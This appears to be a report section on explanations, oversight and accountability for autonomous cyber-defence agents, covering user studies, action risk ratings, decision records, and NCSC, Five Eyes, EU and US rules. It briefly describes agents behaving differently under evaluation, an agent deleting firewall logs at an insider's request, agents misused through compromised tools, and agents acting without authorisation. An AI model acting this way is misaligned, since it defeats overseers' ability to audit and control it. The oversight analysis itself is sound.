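*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four kinds of explanation in a simulated dashboard. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant saw 16 alerts, four with each kind of explanation, and classified each alert as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false alarm.

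| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with an optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The last two designs did clearly better than the first two, but the difference between 78% and 82% could be chance. Written reasons were the fastest to use, although less experienced participants sometimes accepted them uncritically. Counterfactuals took the most time and effort, partly because people could move sliders to see what would have changed the recommendation.

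The study had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show whether any of the explanations worked better than giving none. It also does not report how many of the system's errors people caught. It measured "trust calibration" with a questionnaire, which records how much people trusted the system but not whether the system deserved that trust. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the design advice as preliminary because the sample was small.

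A second experiment, *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), tested how much evidence to show. Its 13 participants were not security analysts, and 12 had never used an intrusion detection system. The study's assistant selected the most relevant groups of features for each alert and displayed the evidence for and against each type of attack, without recommending an answer. Participants judged four alerts with all the evidence, four with only the assistant's selection and four with both available.

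| | All evidence | Selected evidence | Choice of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Average seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |
| People who recognised a difficult false alarm, out of 13 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Average trust rating | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

People were faster and more accurate with the selected evidence. They also did better than the assistant alone, which was correct on about 75% of the alerts. This is encouraging because one purpose of keeping a person involved is to correct the machine. But the gain came from narrowing the evidence rather than adding explanations, since every condition included SHAP explanations. Tiredness may partly explain the poor result with both views, because that condition always came last.

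People gave the explanations slightly higher trust ratings when they saw all the evidence, although they made more mistakes. The difference in ratings is small and may be due to chance, but a developer who chose a design by its trust rating would have picked the less accurate one.

### What general experiments add

Larger experiments outside security have compared the same recommendations with and without explanations. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had online participants judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct, and did not improve their results compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

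Later work has found conditions in which explanations do help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. For example, when the explanation is a route drawn through a large maze, people can check it in seconds, while finding the route themselves may take minutes. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance.

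These effects would probably differ in size in a security operations centre. Paid volunteers answering test questions have little at stake and usually cannot look anything up, whereas an analyst can search logs or call a colleague. Analysts may also be more sceptical. The Sandia team did not open the explanations, so it could hardly have over-relied on them. But an analyst at 2:50 a.m. has less time to check, and an intruder may have planted misleading evidence.

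The finding about easy checking seems more likely to hold, because it concerns the effort needed to find a mistake. An analyst can quickly check "No maintenance is scheduled" if the calendar is one click away, but can check almost nothing in "Feature 31 contributed 0.42", even if it accurately describes the model.

Explaining alerts cannot help operators with attacks that the system did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine did not report it. A study that shows participants only alerts measures only errors of commission, but the practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study feared errors of omission.

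### When there is no time to read

Rajhans's participants needed about 17 to 21 seconds for a simplified alert, and those in Singh and colleagues' study needed more than two minutes. If ransomware encrypted 100 files a second, it would encrypt 2,000 files during a 20-second decision. A system that has to contain an attack within a few seconds must act before anyone can read its explanation.

An explanation then has three possible uses:

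- Prior approval: before the system goes live, managers examine how it decides in staged attacks and routine maintenance, and use this to settle what it may do alone.
- Reversal: minutes after the action, the analyst decides whether to undo it.
- Later review: investigators work out why the system acted and whether to change it.

Each use needs different information, and Revell reports that explanations given step by step and those given after an incident need different designs.

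Over-reliance also takes a different form once the system has acted, because the analyst can accept a wrong isolation without making a decision, just by leaving the server offline. The screen should therefore prompt her to confirm or reverse the isolation within a set time, and show how long the laboratory has been without its results.

Speed matters for ordinary alerts too. A centre that receives 1,000 alerts a day would need about 39 hours of work to examine them all at Singh and colleagues' faster rate. If an agent passed on only 59, as in the earlier triage example, examining those would take about 2 hours and 20 minutes. Detailed explanations are practical only for the alerts that reach a person.

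### Changing what the operator sees

Designers have proposed several ways to make over-reliance less likely:

| Remedy | What the hospital analyst would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | "70% likely to be ransomware; no maintenance data received" | The figure may not match how often the system is right |
| Evidence she can check | Links to the renamed files and the maintenance calendar | True facts may not be what caused the action |
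| The rejected alternative | Why the system did not suspend the account instead | Takes longer to read |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Signs of ransomware beside signs of a migration | Comes too late if the system has already acted |
| Deciding first | The alert, then the system's advice after she has answered | Slower, and may lead her to ignore good advice |

All three people Sandia interviewed about maintaining its classifier wanted the tool to show a confidence figure. But showing confidence alone led to the fewest correct decisions in Rajhans's test, so the figure probably works better alongside other evidence than in place of it. A centre can check the figure against its own records. If the system has isolated 100 servers at 70% confidence, about 30 of those isolations should turn out to have been unnecessary. If 60 were unnecessary, the figure is too high and encourages too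 much trust.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes matching trust signals to the decision the analyst must make. The evidence so far comes from simulation. The paper describes a trial with 25 students and 15 practitioners but leaves it to future work.

The general experiments most strongly support giving analysts evidence they can check. Unlike a persuasive paragraph, such evidence may also help an analyst catch the system's mistake, for example by noticing a missing calendar entry or an unfamiliar file name. But it does not ensure that an explanation is faithful to how the system made its decision, so developers still have to test the system itself.

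None of these studies tested showing operators the action that a defensive system had rejected. The nearest comparisons are Rajhans's counterfactuals and the evidence for and against each type of attack in Singh and colleagues' study, and both did fairly well. Showing why the system chose isolation over suspending an account would also answer the question the analyst is most likely to ask. Such a display therefore seems worth trying, particularly when she has a few minutes to decide whether to reverse the action.

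Having analysts decide before they see the system's recommendation suits cases that can wait. Singh and colleagues warn that delaying a recommendation may make people rely on the system too little, especially experienced analysts who already distrust it. A centre could limit the practice to a random sample of alerts, which would also show how often its analysts' initial decisions differ from the system's.

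Several of these remedies can share a screen if the analyst sees a short version first and opens the rest when she needs it. Rajhans's most accurate design worked this way, and the approach fits what Rastogi and colleagues heard about people skipping long explanations. But Sandia's tool was also behind an expandable menu, and analysts rarely opened it. Anything that could reverse the decision, such as the missing maintenance data, should therefore appear in the short version.

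A more informative trial would compare analysts working with and without explanations under time pressure. It would need enough system errors to measure how often people catch them. Rajhans's study produced 96 decisions for each kind of explanation. If its system had been wrong 10% of the time, only about ten of those decisions would have involved errors, and a fall from five errors caught to two could easily be due to chance. If 24 analysts each judged 50 alerts per condition, the same error rate would give them 120 chances to catch a mistake in each condition. Planting many more errors would allow a shorter trial, but the analysts might notice that the system was unreliable and become more careful than they would be at work.

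## When may a system act without asking, and who answers for it?

A defensive system may reasonably act without asking when a mistake would do little harm and staff can quickly undo it. The people who gave it permission must answer for the result, because software cannot. An explanation helps them judge and correct what the system did, but it doesn't replace testing, limits on the system's powers or a working way to reverse its actions. The law gives little guidance. The EU AI Act largely leaves out tools used only for cybersecurity, and the main US directive on autonomous weapons leaves out cyber capabilities.

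### Why attackers can automate sooner

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in his post *One does not simply defend agentically* that AI will help attackers sooner than defenders. The post starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical and all defensive problems are political, where "political" means organisational. An attacker mainly needs a working exploit and a way to avoid detection, while a defender who wants to change a system needs agreement from the people who rely on it.

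Martin (2026) argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an attacker's software gets a clear sign of success when an exploit works or malware contacts its operator. An agent can keep trying until that happens. Defenders often get no such sign, because an isolated server goes quiet whether or not there was an intruder.

Mistakes can also do more harm in defence than in attack. A failed exploit may only waste an attacker's time, but a defender works on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence, except that they can't reprimand an attacker.

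This helps explain why machines find software flaws more independently than they contain intrusions. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports Chismon as saying that defenders already use offensive techniques such as penetration testing, but usually in ways that protect the business. They test an application before it goes live, or pass the flaws to its developers. The AI Cyber Challenge offered similar conditions, since no patient depended on the program and a crash proved that a flaw was real.

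Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months when Chismon wrote, but Martin noted that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise. The timing fits Chismon's prediction, though most of those attacks exploited ordinary mistakes that organisations could have fixed without a defensive agent.

### What holds attackers back

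Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag that attackers can't give an agent broad access and leave it unsupervised. The agent might scan the wrong target, contact a victim or leave evidence that identifies its operator, who could then go to prison. A defender whose agent breaks remote access may face an outage review, discipline or a lawsuit, but is rarely arrested.

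This restrains some attackers more than others. A spy agency that wants months of secret access could lose it because of one noisy agent. A criminal in a country that won't extradite him has much less to fear. The many failed logins that ARTEX leaves behind have not stopped people from using it.

Krell's advice to defenders is more persuasive, because it works against any attacker. He suggests that organisations approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance. Each machine would have a clear owner, and each action would have a predictable automatic check and a tested way to undo it. Changes with broad or uncertain effects would still need a person's approval. Managers would still have to agree on which machines may go offline, but they could do so before an incident instead of during one.

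Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security also thinks the remaining obstacle is mainly organisational. She cites a demonstration in which her company's testing tool and a coding agent reduced critical vulnerabilities from ten to none in four runs. Her company sells the tool, the case is small, and the result doesn't show whether the repaired software still did everything its users needed.

### Rating the risk of an action

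Chismon also proposes a way to estimate the risk of a defensive action, so that organisations can automate the safest actions first. Martin lists its five criteria as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Donald McFarlane, a board member of the security company Xcape, lists them in Global Security Mag as scope, potency, criticality, rollout confidence and recoverability, which appear to be the same five.

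The hospital might apply them to three actions as follows. The ratings are illustrative and not the NCSC's own.

| Criterion | Advising an analyst | Isolating one laptop | Changing the hospital firewall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: how much could it affect? | One decision | One user | Every department |
| Impact: how strongly would it affect it? | Only through what the analyst does | The laptop loses its network connection | Whole services may stop |
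| Criticality: how important is what it affects? | Depends on the alert | Usually low, but high in an operating theatre | High |
| Predictability: how well can staff foresee the result? | Fairly well | Well, if they know who uses the laptop | Poorly, if nobody has a full list of connections |
| Reversibility: how easily can they undo it? | Easily, before she acts | In minutes | The rule in minutes, its effects perhaps never |
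| Sensible permission | Act freely | Act within limits and tell the analyst at once | Prepare the change for a person to approve |

Advice tends to be the safest use to start with. Chismon's example is an AI that summarises threat reports for human analysts. This still carries some risk, because people who rely too heavily on the system can act on bad advice.

The risk of isolating a laptop is hard to rate because it depends on how the laptop is being used. The same command is harmless on a spare machine in reception and dangerous on one that an anaesthetist is using, so the system needs an accurate list of which laptop is which. One faulty rule could also isolate 400 laptops within a minute, even though each isolation looked low-risk on its own. A limit of, say, three isolations an hour without approval would contain that mistake, but it would also slow the response to a real outbreak.

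Reversing a command, such as a new firewall rule, does not always reverse its effects. Suppose the rule blocks an address that an outside laboratory uses to send urgent blood results. An engineer can delete the rule in seconds, but a doctor may already have treated a patient without the results.

These criteria apply only to the action itself. The decision to take it also depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm waiting would do, as in the earlier one-machine decision. A firewall change that is too risky on an ordinary night may be right when ransomware is spreading from ward to ward. The hospital can set rules for such cases in advance too, for instance by allowing the system to separate two parts of the network if 20 machines start encrypting files within a minute.

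### Other grounds for trust

Explanation, testing, proof, limited permissions and rollback are all reasons to trust a system with such powers. Explanation adds something different to each of the others.

Testing shows how often a system is right in cases like those in the test. If it handles 300 staged incidents without a wrong isolation, its error rate in such cases is probably below 1%, since a system with a 1% rate would manage this only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But if none of the incidents included a file migration, the test gives little evidence of how the system would handle one. An explanation can help developers choose what to test next. If it points to night-time maintenance logins, they know to stage some innocent ones. The security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US (the Five Eyes) warn in joint guidance published by the Australian Signals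 Directorate that agents built on language models may behave differently when someone is evaluating them.

Proof would be stronger, because it covers every case that meets its assumptions. ITPro reports that Chismon wants research into proving deterministically, meaning with certainty and not just high probability, that a "low-risk" action really is low-risk. He gives two examples:

- Could AI analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect?
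- Could AI examine a system and its compiled programs and show every network call they could ever make?

With both answers, the hospital could check a proposed firewall rule against a complete list of connections. Logs alone probably wouldn't be enough, because a backup link that staff use once a year may not appear in six months of records. An account of why the agent proposed the rule adds nothing to a proof based on the complete list, but the analyst needs to know the proof's assumptions, such as whether the list includes a scanner installed last week.

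Limited permissions restrict what an agent can do, whatever its reasons. The Five Eyes agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. It would be true to explain that a user had asked for this, but the logs would still be gone. An agent without permission to delete logs couldn't have deleted them. Explanations become useful when an agent keeps running into a limit, because they help a manager judge whether the limit is too tight or somebody is misdirecting the agent.

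Rollback limits the harm from a mistake only if somebody notices it. If a wrong isolation delays ten laboratory results an hour, two results are delayed if the mistake is noticed and undone after 12 minutes, and 20 if it takes two hours. An explanation of what to check can save the analyst much of that time. It also makes the analyst less likely to undo a correct isolation, which would let the intruder back in.

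Explanation therefore adds most to testing and rollback, where someone has to find a mistake, and least to proofs and limits. If a hospital has none of these four safeguards, good explanations aren't enough reason to let a system act alone.

### What a decision record should contain

For an explanation to be useful later, the system has to save the facts behind each action when it acts. A useful record has six parts, shown here with invented details for the laboratory server:

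| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence seen | 2,300 files renamed; a maintenance login at 1:55 a.m.; maintenance calendar not consulted |
| Alternatives | Suspend the account, block one connection or wait, with the estimated cost of each |
| Rule applied | May isolate a server without approval above 90% confidence; approved by the head of IT in March |
| Action | Command to disconnect the server sent at 2:50 a.m. and completed four seconds later |
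| Effect | Renaming stopped; 14 wards lost access to laboratory results |
| How to reverse it | The duty analyst can reconnect the server in about three minutes; last tested in October |

The analyst would have known where to look if the record had included the words "maintenance calendar not consulted". A record that lists only the evidence for an action would have left them out.

The rule explains why the system was allowed to act, but not why it chose to. A policy could isolate the server because of the maintenance login and still satisfy a rule about confidence. If the agent rejected the alternatives by comparing numerical estimates, the record can store those estimates. If a language model wrote the reasons for rejecting the alternatives, the record should mark those reasons as the model's own account, which may not reflect how the decision was made.

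The record of an action's effect should come from the network and the wards as well as from the agent. CAGE 4's simulator silently dropped some orders, so a record of commands sent would have shown restorations that never took place. The record should also include the software and model versions that Kang and colleagues want to keep.

### How this compares with the Five Eyes guidance

The Five Eyes agencies ask for most of the same material. They recommend logging by default, readable records of the tools an agent used, and references that show where the main parts of its answer came from. They also want agents to be unable to write to the logs, and a person to review any request to delete logs. But they treat rollback as a feature of the whole system, and don't specifically ask for the rejected alternatives or the rule behind each action.

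The guidance goes further on identity than the six-part record. In one of its scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool and uses it to act through a trusted purchasing agent, changing contracts and approving payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the agent had permission to do these things. A decision record should therefore identify who or what made the request. The agencies also recommend several independent monitoring systems, and an alert when an agent's stated intentions differ from its behaviour.

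The agencies acknowledge that long chains of reasoning produce huge, repetitive logs, and that an agent may act differently when it receives the same prompt twice, so investigators can't always reproduce a decision. A one-page record that links to the full log would help investigators handle the volume. The agencies also recommend "interpretability tools" to show the reasoning behind decisions, but the tests of reasoning traces and probes suggest that no current tool does this reliably.

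Their limits on autonomy are stricter than those in many plans for defensive agents. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to require a person's approval before any high-impact action. Like Chismon, they would classify actions partly by impact and reversibility, but they also consider likelihood. The system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval. If a hospital let the agent rate the risk of its own actions, the agent would in practice be making that decision.

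For moderate-risk actions, the agencies suggest that several agents agree first. This protects against one compromised agent, but less well against mistakes caused by information that all the agents lack, such as the migration schedule.

In August 2026, after several incidents in which agents acted without authorisation, the NCSC published its own interim advice. DIGIT reports that the central recommendation is to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* adds that an organisation should always be able to halt an agent at once, and should make it easy for outsiders to recognise that the agent's traffic comes from the organisation. But halting an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, so if the analyst stops the hospital's agent at 2:55 a.m., the server will still be disconnected.

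### Who answers for a mistake

The NCSC wants organisations to decide who is responsible for an agent before they deploy it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, they should know who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. An agent isn't ready for use if they cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

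McFarlane proposes that the law should base liability on control, causation, intent and duty of care. Under this proposal, someone who deliberately uses AI to attack would bear the main responsibility. An operator would be liable for giving an agent excessive power without proper supervision, an integrator for an unsafe installation, and a model's developer for foreseeable defects that contributed to the harm.

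Suppose the isolation during the migration delayed a result and a patient came to harm. On McFarlane's principle, responsibility might be shared:

- The hospital approved a rule that didn't require a check of the maintenance calendar.
- The IT department didn't tell the defensive system about the migration.
- The supplier sold a policy that reacted to maintenance accounts, which reasonable testing might have revealed.
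- The analyst left the server offline, which counts against her only if she had the time, information and authority to reconnect it.

The decision record would help separate these causes. Without one, the analyst is the easiest person to blame, because she was on duty. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails.

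### European law

The EU AI Act places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them to keep logs automatically and to let users interpret the output and use it properly. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. These duties would help the hospital's analyst.

They don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

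Even then, most autonomous cyber defence will probably fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. One listed area covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Hospital networks are not on that list, and the Act's introductory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent that also controlled a water company's pumps might lose that exclusion. A system that evaluated employees' behaviour as well as detecting intruders might count as high-risk under the employment heading.

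The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, but not when the system is high-risk only because it protects critical infrastructure. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same agent to an army and a hospital, the exclusion covers only the army's use.

*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, identifies a wider gap in existing cybersecurity rules, which assume human attackers, identifiable operators and attacks that proceed in sequence. Their example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million agent accounts, or nearly 90 each. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that tracing who is accountable for an action becomes much harder at that scale.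 A social network is weak evidence about cyberattacks, but an investigator who finds an agent in a hospital's network faces the same problem, because the agent's reasoning may show its immediate goal without revealing who set it.

They recommend that the EU monitor autonomous agents in real time, invest in AI defences and depend less on US models. When they wrote, a US export-control order had led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all customers. If a European hospital's defensive agent had run on one of those models, the hospital could have lost that protection overnight. It could also have lost the ability to rerun the agent's past decisions to find out what had caused them.

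### Military and offensive use

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that it calls for technology that relevant staff can audit and explain. But the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", and the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed that exclusion in March. The exclusion may not last, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

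The directive's categories also differ slightly from those used for cyber defence. A guided missile counts as semi-autonomous, or "in the loop", if a person selected its target, even though nobody approves its movements after launch. A cyber agent may choose dozens of machines on the way to its target, so choosing the final target gives a person much less control over what the agent does.

Offensive cyber capabilities have their own testing rules. The Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026) took effect on 15 July, replacing a 2022 version. General US targeting doctrine has also moved towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision approved in April 2026 that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The same document acknowledges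 "serious moral and legal dilemmas", while a Pentagon official insisted that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions.

Suppose a state at war wants an agent to disable an enemy's air-defence server. Before authorising it, the commander would need to know:

- why the system identified this server as the military target, and how certain that is
- which civilian services depend on the server or on any machine along the route
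- what the agent may do on its own, and where it must stop
- whether the commander can recall it, and whether its effects would end if it stopped

A legal reviewer must apply the law of armed conflict, which requires that an attack be directed at a military target and that the expected civilian harm not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. A reviewer assessing the agent before use therefore needs evidence of how it behaves across many networks, including whether it can spread beyond the intended one. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the UK and US governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world.

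The agent's stated reason may not answer the legal question. Suppose it reached the air-defence server through a cloud provider that also hosted a hospital's records, and gave as its reason that this route had the highest chance of success. That explanation could accurately describe how the agent chose the route, and it would show that the agent had not weighed the harm to the hospital, perhaps because its designers never gave it any information about civilian use. The reviewer would need tests in which a civilian service shares the target's network, to see whether the agent changes its route or stops.
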